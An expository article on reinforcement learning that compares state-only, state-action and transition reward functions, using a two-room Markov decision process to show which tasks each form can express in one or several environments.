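# Rewards on states, state-action pairs and transitions: which tasks each can express

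## Three forms of reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces these rewards. For instance, a designer who wants a robot to get out of a maze can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside, so the robot maximises its total reward by leaving as soon as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

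A reward function may depend on the agent's current state alone, on the state and the action the agent takes in it, or on the state, the action and the next state. These forms are not interchangeable, although most textbooks choose one in a line or two, and for many purposes that does no harm. Seeing where they differ takes a little formalism.

### A world of two rooms

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A very small example, slightly simplified from a proof in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), shows all the parts of an MDP.

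The *states* are room 1 and room 2. In general, a state has to record everything about the past that affects the future (this is the "Markov" in the name), and here the room is enough. The *actions* are a1 and a2, both available in either room. The *dynamics* are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of each next state s', given the current state s and the action a. There are two versions of the dynamics, wiring X and wiring Y. In wiring X, a1 leaves the agent where it is and a2 takes it to the other room, so P(room 2 | room 1, a2) = 1. Wiring Y reverses these effects, so a1 switches rooms and a2 stays. The agent starts in either room with probability 1/2. Abel and colleagues add a separate start state from which the first room is chosen at random, but leaving it out doesn't change how different ways of acting in the rooms compare.

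A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Policies may randomise, but a deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so this world has four deterministic policies. The policy π12 takes a1 in room 1 and a2 in room 2, and π11, π21 and π22 are named the same way. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. In wiring X, π12 started in room 2 produces the trajectory room 2, a2, room 1, a1, room 1, a1, and so on.

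The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

An agent that receives 1 at every step forever therefore has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *value* of a policy is its expected return from the start. If a policy's return is 10 when the coin puts the agent in room 1 and 8 when it puts the agent in room 2, the policy's value is 9. The *environment* is everything in an MDP except the reward function (states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and start).

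One more quantity does a lot of work in this subject. The *occupancy* of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits it makes to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action:

$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Under π12 in wiring X with γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in room 1 stays there by taking a1, so it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to (room 1, a1). An agent that starts in room 2 makes one visit to (room 2, a2), moves to room 1, and then makes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to (room 1, a1). Averaging over the coin toss gives an occupancy of 9.5 for (room 1, a1) and 0.5 for (room 2, a2). These sum to 10, as the entries of every policy's occupancy must when γ = 0.9. In wiring Y, the same policy has occupancies of 0.5 and 9.5 for these pairs, because a1 moves the agent out of room 1 and a2 keeps it in room 2.

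Occupancy is useful because it separates what the agent does from what the designer rewards. Abel and colleagues note that a policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of occupancy times reward. If the reward is 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2, π12 in wiring X has value 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. If the reward also depends on the next state, one first splits each occupancy entry among the possible next states in proportion to P(s'|s,a).

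### The three signatures

The *signature* of a reward function is the list of arguments it takes.

- A *state-only reward*, R(s), depends on the state alone. Example: 1 in room 1, −1 in room 2.
- A *state-action reward*, R(s,a), depends on the state and the action taken in it. Example: −0.2 whenever the agent takes a2, in either room, as a charge for using that action.
- A *transition reward*, R(s,a,s'), depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. Example: 1 for passing from room 1 to room 2, whichever action brought it about.

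In the two rooms, a designer specifies two numbers for a state-only reward, four for a state-action reward and eight for a transition reward. Four of the eight are for transitions that cannot happen in wiring X, and these are exactly the transitions that happen in wiring Y. Each form is a special case of the next. A state-only reward is a state-action reward that has the same entry for every action, and a state-action reward is a transition reward that has the same entry for every next state. So a transition reward can represent anything the other two can. The converse is false for the functions themselves, because no assignment of one number to each room reproduces a penalty on a2.

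The reward depends on the next state in the recycling robot example from Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The robot collects empty cans and runs on a battery. If it searches for cans while the charge is low, then with probability β the charge stays low and the robot earns its usual haul of cans. With probability 1 − β the battery dies, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. Both outcomes follow from the same state and action, so only the next state, low or high charge, distinguishes the two rewards.

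One can still assign a single number to searching on a low battery by *averaging out the next state*:

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

With β = 0.8 and two cans per search, this gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1, a reward the robot never actually receives. R(s,a) can therefore denote either a reward that depends only on the state and action or the mean of a reward that depends on more, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines r(s,a) as an expected reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the transition form and also averages over the policy's actions to get r(s). This r(s) depends on the policy, so it differs from the state-only reward described above, which a designer could write down without knowing how the agent will act.

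The names for these forms can also mislead. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, call R(s,a,s') "transition-based" and R(s,a) "state-based", although R(s,a) also depends on the action. Later in the paper they also use "state-based" for a reward on the state alone, and they acknowledge that this usage is loose. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep both names. A theorem of theirs about "state-based" rewards may therefore concern state-action rewards, and only the reward function's list of arguments reliably shows which form is meant.

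Textbooks also differ on the default. Poole and Mackworth's *Reinforcement Learning Problem* and MIT's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* use R(s,a). Brown's *Intro/Refresher on MDPs and Reinforcement Learning* gives R(s,a,s') and adds "Sometimes just R(s), R(s,a), or R(s')". Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions*, from the third edition of their AI textbook, uses R(s), and its running example is a grid with a reward attached to each square. The tutorial *MDP* reproduces another version of that example's caption, which attaches the same rewards to the transitions.

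In a footnote, Russell and Norvig remark that allowing R(s,a,s') "does not change the problem in any fundamental way". They base this on an exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, in which the reader converts an MDP with a transition reward into one with a state-action reward, and that into one with a state-only reward, while keeping the optimal policies in correspondence. Each conversion produces a different MDP, and the remark depends on this freedom to rebuild the states. If the states and actions are fixed, for example at two rooms and two actions, choosing R(s) restricts which tasks the reward can express.

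The books also differ on when the reward arrives. Russell and Norvig count the starting state's reward first, without discounting it. Sutton and Barto write the reward for the action at time t as R with subscript t + 1, to stress that it arrives with the next state. They regret in a footnote that the subscript t is also widely used. It can matter whether an agent collects a room's reward on entering or on leaving.

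### What it means for a reward to express a task

To compare the three forms, we need a way to define a task without mentioning reward. Abel and colleagues do this with two characters: Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Since Alice's task is separate from the reward function she writes, we can ask whether the reward function captures the task.

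The obvious candidate for what Alice wants is a goal, or a single best policy. Abel and colleagues find this too thin. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" leaves open whether walking into the fire is any worse than standing still forever, and Alice may well care. So they work with three kinds of task:

- A *set of acceptable policies* lists the policies Alice would be content with. A reward function expresses it when every policy on the list is optimal and every policy off the list has strictly lower value.
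- An *ordering of policies* states, for some or all pairs of policies, which is better or that they tie. A reward function expresses it when the values come out in that order.
- An *ordering of trajectories* does the same for sequences of N state-action pairs from the start state. A reward function expresses it when the discounted N-step returns come out in that order.

The list of acceptable policies in the first kind of task may have just one member, in which case the task specifies a single best policy. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser reading, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. They treat the strict reading, which requires acceptable policies to have equal value, as standard because it makes a set of acceptable policies an ordering of policies with just two tiers.

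The two rooms can illustrate all three forms. One example uses wiring X with γ = 0.9 and a state-only reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2.

| Policy | Behaviour in wiring X | Discounted visits to room 1 | Discounted visits to room 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π12 | goes to room 1 and stays | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| π11 | stays wherever it starts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| π22 | switches at every step | 5 | 5 | 0 |
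| π21 | goes to room 2 and stays | 0.5 | 9.5 | −9 |

If Alice's task is the set containing only π12, this reward expresses it, because π12 is strictly better than the other three policies. The reward also expresses the ordering that puts π12 first, π11 and π22 tied for second, and π21 last. Over a two-step trajectory from room 1, an agent that takes a1 first spends both steps in room 1 and gets a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while an agent that takes a2 first gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The reward therefore expresses a preference for staying over switching on the first step. It ranks both choices of second action equally, because the trajectory ends before that action can affect the return.

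The particular numbers have no meaning beyond these comparisons. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use terms from linguistics to describe reward as the form of a goal and a preference over policies as its meaning, so two reward functions that look quite different can mean the same thing. Replacing 1 and −1 in the example with 7 and 5 raises every reward by 6, and so raises every value by 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. The four policies are now worth 69, 60, 60 and 51, but their order is the same, so the task is too.

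Under this definition, Alice compares only deterministic policies, and she compares them by their value from the start state. The discount factor is part of the environment, so she can't adjust it to suit the task. The definition also doesn't cover how quickly Bob learns, so a reward that expresses a task perfectly may still be slow to learn from.

Abel and colleagues study what they call Markov reward, meaning any reward that depends on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on the earlier history. They prove that some tasks of each kind can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which rules out all three signatures for those tasks. When a Markov reward does exist for a task, a state-only reward may or may not be enough. The signature also varies between their proofs. The occupancy formula is defined over state-action pairs, a result about several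 environments assumes state-only rewards, and a result about computational difficulty uses a reward on the next state, R(s'). Their general theorems therefore leave open which tasks one signature can express and another can't, a narrower question that anyone about to write a reward function faces.

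## Choosing a signature for one known environment

Suppose a designer knows the dynamics of one environment and wants an agent that maximises expected return there to follow certain policies. In this setting, R(s,a,s') can't express anything that R(s,a) can't, so the designer only has to decide whether R(s) is enough. Often it isn't, and some tasks can't be expressed with any of the three signatures.

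### Averaging out the next state

Write J(π) for the value of a policy π under a transition reward, and consider the reward at a single time t. Once the agent is in state s and has taken action a, the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a), whatever the policy and whatever happened earlier. The expected reward for that step is therefore the mean over next states, computed as for the recycling robot and written r(s,a) from here on. Weighting this mean by the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at time t, and then adding up over all times with their discounts, produces exactly the occupancy:

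$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

In a known environment, a designer can replace any transition reward with its mean over next states, which depends only on the state and action, without changing any policy's value. Conversely, every state-action reward is already a transition reward that ignores the next state. The two signatures therefore express the same sets of acceptable policies and the same orderings of policies.

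For example, suppose the door between the two rooms sticks one time in five, so a2 in room 1 leads to room 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in room 1. The designer gives a reward of 1 for getting through and −2 for a stuck door, which averages to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If a policy makes 5 discounted visits to (room 1, a2), the agent is expected to get through on 4 and fail on 1, for a total reward of 4 − 2 = 2. A flat reward of 0.4 per visit gives the same total.

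*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) uses the same average to compare the three signatures. It points out that one transition reward can have different averages under different dynamics, so the equivalence holds for one environment at a time. The equivalence also concerns only expected return, since rewards with equal means can produce returns with very different spreads.

A state-action reward cannot express every ordering of trajectories, because trajectories can differ by chance alone. Suppose an agent has only one action, which leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, and the trajectory ends after that step. A transition reward can rank the two outcomes by assigning 1 to the good one and 0 to the bad one. A state-action reward assigns the same r(s,a) to both, so they tie. This example does not compare policies, because an agent with one action has only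 one policy.

Abel and colleagues define a trajectory by its states and actions alone, so the two outcomes of this single step are the same trajectory and the difference between state-action and transition rewards disappears. It returns with two steps. Suppose there is also a start state from which either action may lead to either room, and the designer prefers trajectories in which a1 led to room 1 or a2 led to room 2 to all others. The agent always takes a1 on the second step. After a first a1, room 1 must yield more reward than room 2, so a state-action reward needs R(room 1, a1) > R(room 2, a1). After a first a2, it needs R(room 2, a1) > R(room 1, a1), and no reward can satisfy both. A transition reward can give 1 for each of the two preferred transitions out of the start state. In a deterministic environment such as wiring X, the difference disappears because the state and action already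 determine the next state.

### What a state-only reward loses

If the reward is R(s), the sum above simplifies:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} \rho(s)\, R(s), \qquad \rho(s) = \sum_a \rho(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same state occupancy therefore have the same value under every state-only reward. In wiring X with the coin-toss start, the policy that always stays (π11) and the policy that always switches (π22) both make 5 discounted visits to each room. They would therefore tie under any rewards on the rooms, not just the 1 and −1 that gave both policies a value of 0 in the earlier table. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward each time the agent takes a2 separates them, giving values of 0 for staying and −2 for switching.

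State-action occupancy keeps the information that state occupancy loses. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total visits to s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). So ρ(s,a) determines the policy in every state the agent visits.

A state-only reward can also fail when the occupancies all differ. Suppose the agent starts in room 1 of wiring X and the task is to alternate, which means switching rooms at every step forever. Let γ = 0.9, and let R1 and R2 be the rewards in rooms 1 and 2. The possible behaviours compare as follows.

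| Behaviour from room 1 | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Value under R(s) | Value if a2 pays 1 and a1 pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep switching (π22) | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 R1 + 4.74 R2 | 10 |
| never switch (π11, π12) | 10 | 0 | 10 R1 | 0 |
| switch once, then stay (π21) | 1 | 9 | R1 + 9 R2 | 1 |

For "keep switching" to beat "never switch", 4.74 R2 must exceed 4.74 R1, so R2 > R1. For it to beat "switch once", 4.26 R1 must exceed 4.26 R2, so R1 > R2. No values of R1 and R2 satisfy both conditions. If R2 is higher, the agent does best by going to room 2 and staying there. If R1 is higher, it does best by never leaving room 1. If they are equal, all the behaviours tie.

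The visit counts also show the failure. The row for "keep switching" is a weighted average of the other two rows, about 47% "never switch" and 53% "switch once". Its value under any R(s) is the same weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed both of them.

A state-action reward handles the task easily, as the last column shows. A reward of 1 for the switch action gives alternating a value of 10, compared with 0 and 1 for the alternatives. A transition reward of 1 for any change of room gives the same values in wiring X. Using R(s) would require enlarging the state so that it records the switch.

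### Singling out one policy

Rewarding the switch is one case of a general method. For any deterministic policy π, we can set R(s,a) = 1 when a is the action π prescribes in s, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, for a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. No policy can receive more than 1 per step, so an agent that takes a different action in any state it reaches can't make up the lost reward later and gets a lower value.

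The one exception is a policy that differs from π only in states π never reaches, which produces the same behaviour as π and so ties with it. From room 1 in wiring X, π11 and π12 both stay put forever. They differ only in what the agent would do in room 2, so no reward of any signature can make π11 acceptable and π12 unacceptable. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a task consistent if no acceptable policy has the same state-action occupancy as an unacceptable one, and sets inconsistent tasks aside as degenerate. That seems right, since the agent's behaviour could not reveal which of the two policies it was following.

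*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, including one that randomises, is optimal under some reward. A randomising policy can't be the only optimal one, though, because in that construction every policy that sticks to the actions it uses is also optimal. Batra shows that if a deterministic policy π is already tied for best, adding any ε > 0 to the reward for its prescribed actions makes each alternative action worse by ε, so π becomes uniquely optimal from every state.

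No such guarantee exists for state-only rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal, and, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, they assumed that the reward depends only on the state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, gives their condition. A policy that takes the same action a* in every state is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

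$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each current state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R is the list of values from each state when the agent keeps taking a*. The symbol ⪰ means the inequality holds for every entry. Wherever the agent is, a* must lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those a leads to. Assuming that a* is the same action in every state loses no generality, because one can relabel the actions. Batra writes the condition directly for policies that prescribe different actions in different states.

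With a state reward, the condition compares only the future rewards that follow each action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows why: the agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels in the comparison. A state-action reward doesn't cancel, so the designer can always make up for a worse future by giving the prescribed action a larger immediate reward.

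For the alternating task, a* is a2, which moves the agent to the other room. Solving for the values gives

$$V(\text{room 2}) - V(\text{room 1}) = \frac{R_2 - R_1}{1 + \gamma} = \frac{R_2 - R_1}{1.9}$$

The condition requires this difference to be at least zero in room 1, since a2 leads to room 2 and a1 doesn't. In room 2 it requires the difference to be at most zero. Both hold only if R1 = R2, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell treat such degeneracy, where many rewards fit the same behaviour, as a key issue. They suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from the others as much as possible, but no state-only reward separates an alternating agent's policy from the others.

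### A task that defeats all three signatures

A state-action reward can single out any one deterministic policy, except for what the policy does in states it never reaches, but it can't express every set of acceptable policies. The standard counterexample, from Abel and colleagues, resembles the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both"). The acceptable policies, π12 and π21, use each action in exactly one room, and the unacceptable ones, π11 and π22, use the same action in both.

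This task is reasonable in wiring X with the coin-toss start. π12 settles in room 1 and π21 settles in room 2, so the task is to settle in the same room every time, and either room will do.

Suppose some reward makes both π12 and π21 optimal. In room 1, π12 takes a1 and π21 takes a2, so both actions must be optimal there. The same holds in room 2. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so π11 and π22 are optimal too, and the reward doesn't exclude them. With a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one room can't depend on which of several optimal actions the agent takes in the other room.

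The state-action occupancies give an independent check.

| Policy | (room 1, a1) | (room 1, a2) | (room 2, a1) | (room 2, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π12 (acceptable) | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| π21 (acceptable) | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| π11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Averaging the two acceptable rows gives 4.75, 0.25, 4.75, 0.25. Taking 95% of the π11 row and 5% of the π22 row gives the same four numbers. Values are linear in occupancy, so for every state-action reward

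$$0.5\,J(\pi_{12}) + 0.5\,J(\pi_{21}) = 0.95\,J(\pi_{11}) + 0.05\,J(\pi_{22})$$

If both policies on the left were better than both on the right, the left side would be larger, which it never is. The task therefore also can't be expressed on the looser reading, which lets acceptable policies differ in value. A transition reward gives the same values as its average over next states, and a state-only reward is a special case of a state-action reward, so neither can express the task.

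Miura describes this geometrically, with each policy's occupancy as a point. A single reward can put all the acceptable policies, and only those, at or above a pass mark exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. Miura also connects the failure to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns how preferences must carry over to random mixtures of options. In this example, a coin toss between the two acceptable policies yields the same expected visits as a 95–5 lottery between the two unacceptable ones.

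When the agent may start in any state, a reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if the set contains every policy that can be assembled by picking, in each state, an action that some member takes there. By the mix-and-match argument, if all the members are optimal, so are these combinations. If the set contains them all, a reward of 1 for the actions its members take in each state and 0 for all others expresses it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which the acceptable policies are "always go left", "always go right", "always go up" and "always go down". In every square, each direction is taken by one of these policies, so any reward that makes all four optimal makes every policy optimal.

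The four policies of the two-room environment form 15 non-empty sets, few enough to count through. In wiring X with the coin-toss start:

- State-only rewards express 3 of them: {π12}, {π21} and the set of all four policies.
- State-action and transition rewards express 9. These are the four single policies, the four pairs that agree on the action in one room, and the full set.
- No Markov reward expresses the other 6, which are {π12, π21}, {π11, π22} and the four sets of three.

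*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes a two-state environment in which giving three policies equal value forces the fourth to have that value too. The sets of three fail here for the same reason, but some of them can be expressed under the looser reading. If a2 has a reward of −1 and a1 has a reward of 0, π11 is worth 0, π12 and π21 are worth −0.5 each, and π22 is worth −10. All three policies in {π11, π12, π21} are better than π22, though not equally good.

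Abel and colleagues show that the XOR task is inexpressible under any dynamics and any discount factor. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for each kind of task, there is some environment with an inexpressible task of that kind. This doesn't imply that every environment has one. In an informal restatement, Abel and Ho write that an inexpressible set of acceptable policies exists for *any* finite environment, which is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions has two deterministic policies, and a state-action reward can make either one better or make them tie, so it can express every possible set of acceptable policies.

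Miura handles the XOR task by using several reward functions at once, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. In wiring X, the discounted number of times the agent uses a2 is 0.5 for both acceptable policies, 0 for π11 and 10 for π22. Requiring this number to lie between 0.25 and 5 selects only the two acceptable policies. The method works for every consistent set of deterministic policies and needs at most one reward function per unacceptable policy, but the agent must satisfy constraints instead of maximising a single return.

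### Testing a task with a linear program

A designer doesn't have to reason through each case by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and returns either a reward that expresses the set or the answer that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the numbers R(s,a), and the steps are:

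1. List the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy. Each policy's value is then a known linear expression in the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value.
4. Require every fringe policy to be worse than the acceptable ones by at least a margin ε.
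5. Maximise ε. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a suitable reward, and if it is zero there is none.

Doubling all the rewards doubles the margin, so in practice one also has to bound the rewards, say between −1 and 1. The fringe suffices because one can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each changing its action in one state. The series has to pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. So every unacceptable policy is at most as good as some fringe policy, which is already worse than the acceptable ones.

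We can test whether a state-only reward is enough by adding the constraint R(s,a) = R(s,a') for every state s and every pair of actions a and a'. These constraints are also linear, so the same method works. A transition reward needs no separate test, because averaging it over next states gives a state-action reward with the same values.

For the alternating task from room 1, the only acceptable policy is π22, and the fringe consists of π12 and π21. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin is 18. A reward of 1 for switching and −1 for staying achieves this margin, because it gives π22 a value of 10, π21 a value of −8 and π12 a value of −10. Adding the state-only constraints reduces the two requirements to ε ≤ 4.74(R2 − R1) and ε ≤ 4.26(R1 − R2). No positive ε satisfies both, so the largest margin drops to zero. For the XOR task, the largest margin is zero even without those constraints.

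Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, so the XOR task is clearly not an isolated case. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the exact shares depend on how the researchers generated the environments.

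The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any finite environment if rewards can be arbitrary numbers. If the designer must choose from a fixed, finite set of rewards, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this for orderings of policies with rewards of 0 or 1 on the next state. The method also needs the dynamics and an explicit list of acceptable policies, which few designers of large systems could write down. They can still look for two behaviours that visit the same states equally often but that they value differently. Finding such a pair rules out R(s) without any computation.

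## Writing one reward for several environments

Averaging out the next state is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. For the recycling robot, searching on a low battery was worth 1 on average, because the battery held its charge with probability 0.8. With an older battery that holds its charge only half the time, the average falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. The transition reward (two cans for a search, −3 for a rescue) is still correct, but a fixed reward of 1 for searching on a low battery would now encourage the robot to search even though it runs out of charge half the time.

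*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes the same fault in deterministic environments, where one can turn a reward that depends on the next state into a state-action reward by filling in the next state that the dynamics produce. Under other dynamics, the filled-in state may be wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add that designers rarely know the transition probabilities, so R(s,a,s') can be easier to specify even where R(s,a) would be enough. R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') are no longer equivalent when there are several environments, so the designer has to choose among all three signatures.

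### The same policy in opposite wirings

In Theorem 4.7, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward is suitable in all of them. The environments share their states and actions but differ in what the actions do. The proof uses wirings X and Y, with γ = 0.95 and a separate start state that leads to each room with probability 0.5. The task is to follow the policy π12, which takes a1 in room 1 and a2 in room 2.

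The earlier reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2 expresses this task in wiring X, but no state-only reward expresses it in both X and wiring Y. In X, π12 settles in room 1 and π21 in room 2, so π12 earns more than π21 only if room 1 has the higher reward. In Y, π12 settles in room 2 and π21 in room 1, so room 2 must have the higher reward. Reversing the signs of X's reward works in Y, but reusing it unchanged makes π12 the worst of the four policies.

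This proof covers state-only rewards, and Abel and colleagues write only that they "suspect similar cases exist" for the other two signatures. Their own example isn't such a case, because the earlier method for singling out one policy works in both environments. It gives a reward of 1 for (room 1, a1) and (room 2, a2) and 0 otherwise. An agent following π12 gets 0 in the start state and 1 at every later step, so its value is 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19. In both wirings, π11 and π22 are worth 9.5 each and π21 is worth 0. In this example, then, Alice needs to know which environment Bob will inhabit only if she is limited to rewarding states. Abel and colleagues' interpretation of the theorem, that she must know precisely which environment it will be, is too strong here.

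For sets of acceptable policies, their suspicion is wrong in one important case, when the agent may start in any state. The mix-and-match condition from the previous section then depends only on the policies, not on the dynamics, so if a set meets it, the same state-action reward works in every such environment.

The suspicion is correct for orderings of policies, and a small example gives a task that no single reward of any of the three signatures can express. The example uses wiring X with two different coins, a fair one and one that starts the agent in room 1 with probability 0.8. The task requires π12 and π21 to tie and both to beat π11, the policy that always stays put.

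- π12 differs from π11 only when the agent starts in room 2. Call the extra return in that case A.
- π21 differs from π11 only when the agent starts in room 1. Call the extra return in that case C.

With the fair coin, a tie requires 0.5A = 0.5C, so A = C. With the biased coin, it requires 0.2A = 0.8C, so A = 4C. Both hold only if A and C are zero, but then neither policy beats π11. It is easy to write a reward for either coin alone. If the reward for a1 is 0, the reward for a2 can be 1 in both rooms for the fair coin, or 1 in room 1 and 4 in room 2 for the biased one. Since wiring X is deterministic, a transition reward does no better.

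### The same outcome in opposite wirings

The alternating task fixes the outcome and lets the policy vary, the reverse of the theorem's task. Suppose the agent starts in room 1 with γ = 0.9 and must switch rooms at every step, in both wirings. Rewarding the switch action was enough in wiring X, but that action is a2 in X and a1 in Y. The acceptable policy is therefore π22 in X and π11 in Y.

The transition reward of 1 for any change of room (s' ≠ s) still works, because it gives each behaviour the same value in wiring Y as in wiring X.

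No state-action reward works in both. Write x₁ and x₂ for the rewards of a1 and a2 in room 1, and y₁ and y₂ for their rewards in room 2. In each wiring, alternating has to beat never switching and has to beat switching once. With the visit counts from the previous section, this gives four inequalities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{X, against never switching:}\quad & 5.26\,x_2 + 4.74\,y_2 > 10\,x_1\\
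\text{Y, against never switching:}\quad & 5.26\,x_1 + 4.74\,y_1 > 10\,x_2\\
\text{X, against switching once:}\quad & 5.26\,x_2 + 4.74\,y_2 > x_2 + 9\,y_1\\
\text{Y, against switching once:}\quad & 5.26\,x_1 + 4.74\,y_1 > x_1 + 9\,y_2
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives 4.74(y₁ + y₂) > 4.74(x₁ + x₂), so the rewards of room 1 must sum to less than those of room 2. Adding the last two gives 4.26(x₁ + x₂) > 4.26(y₁ + y₂), so the rewards of room 1 must also sum to more. Therefore, no choice of the four rewards satisfies all the inequalities.

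The addition works because each action switches rooms in one wiring and stays in the other. Across both wirings, the action therefore does not determine whether the agent switches rooms, and only the total for each room is left. These totals act like a state-only reward, which cannot express this task even in a single wiring.

### Solving for several environments at once

A designer with a list of known environments can compute the answer instead of finding such arguments by hand. Proposition 4.6 of Abel and colleagues extends their linear program to any finite list of environments with the same states and actions. The designer writes each environment's constraints using its own visit counts, then solves them all together for one set of rewards. This still takes polynomial time and either finds a reward that works in every listed environment or shows that none exists. The proposition is about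 one task given as policies or trajectories, but the same method works for a task like alternating if each environment's constraints use its own acceptable policy.

In a single environment, an average can replace the transition rewards. No single average can do this across several environments, so transition rewards need their own test. The unknowns in that test must be the transition rewards themselves, but the constraints remain linear.

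The table gives the largest margin that one reward can achieve in both wirings, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. As before, a margin of zero means that no reward works. In the first two rows a coin toss decides which room the agent starts in, and in the third row it starts in room 1.

| Task in both wirings | Acceptable in X | Acceptable in Y | R(s) | R(s,a) | R(s,a,s') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
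| be in room 1 as much as possible | π12 | π21 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| take a1 in room 1 and a2 in room 2 | π12 | π12 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| switch rooms at every step | π22 | π11 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

For the task in the second row, R(s) achieves a margin of 9 in either wiring alone. The margin drops to zero only when the designer combines the constraints from both wirings.

Most designers tune rewards by hand. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) report that a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment tends to break it in another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infers a common reward, assuming that the behaviour each separate reward produces in its own environment scores well under the common one. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took people 51% less time on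 average than designing one reward for all the environments. It also led to 70% less regret, meaning lost true reward, in environments the designers had not seen. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered.

In the grid-world study, though, the researchers had picked a true common reward in advance. The task in the second row has no common state-only reward. A designer restricted to R(s) would write (1, −1) for wiring X and (−1, 1) for wiring Y. Both are correct, but no method can combine them into one state-only reward that works for both wirings. Learning from feedback has a related problem. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) argues that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave a reward that fails in others.

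### Conduct, events and conditions

The three rows of the table suggest a rule for choosing a signature when the dynamics may vary:

- A task about *conduct*, meaning what the agent does regardless of what comes of it, needs the action.
- A task about *events*, meaning changes from one state to another however they come about, needs the transition.
- A task about *conditions*, meaning how things stand, may need only the state.

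A task is about conduct if the agent should still take the same actions after their effects change. If the agent should instead act differently to get the same result, the task is about events or conditions.

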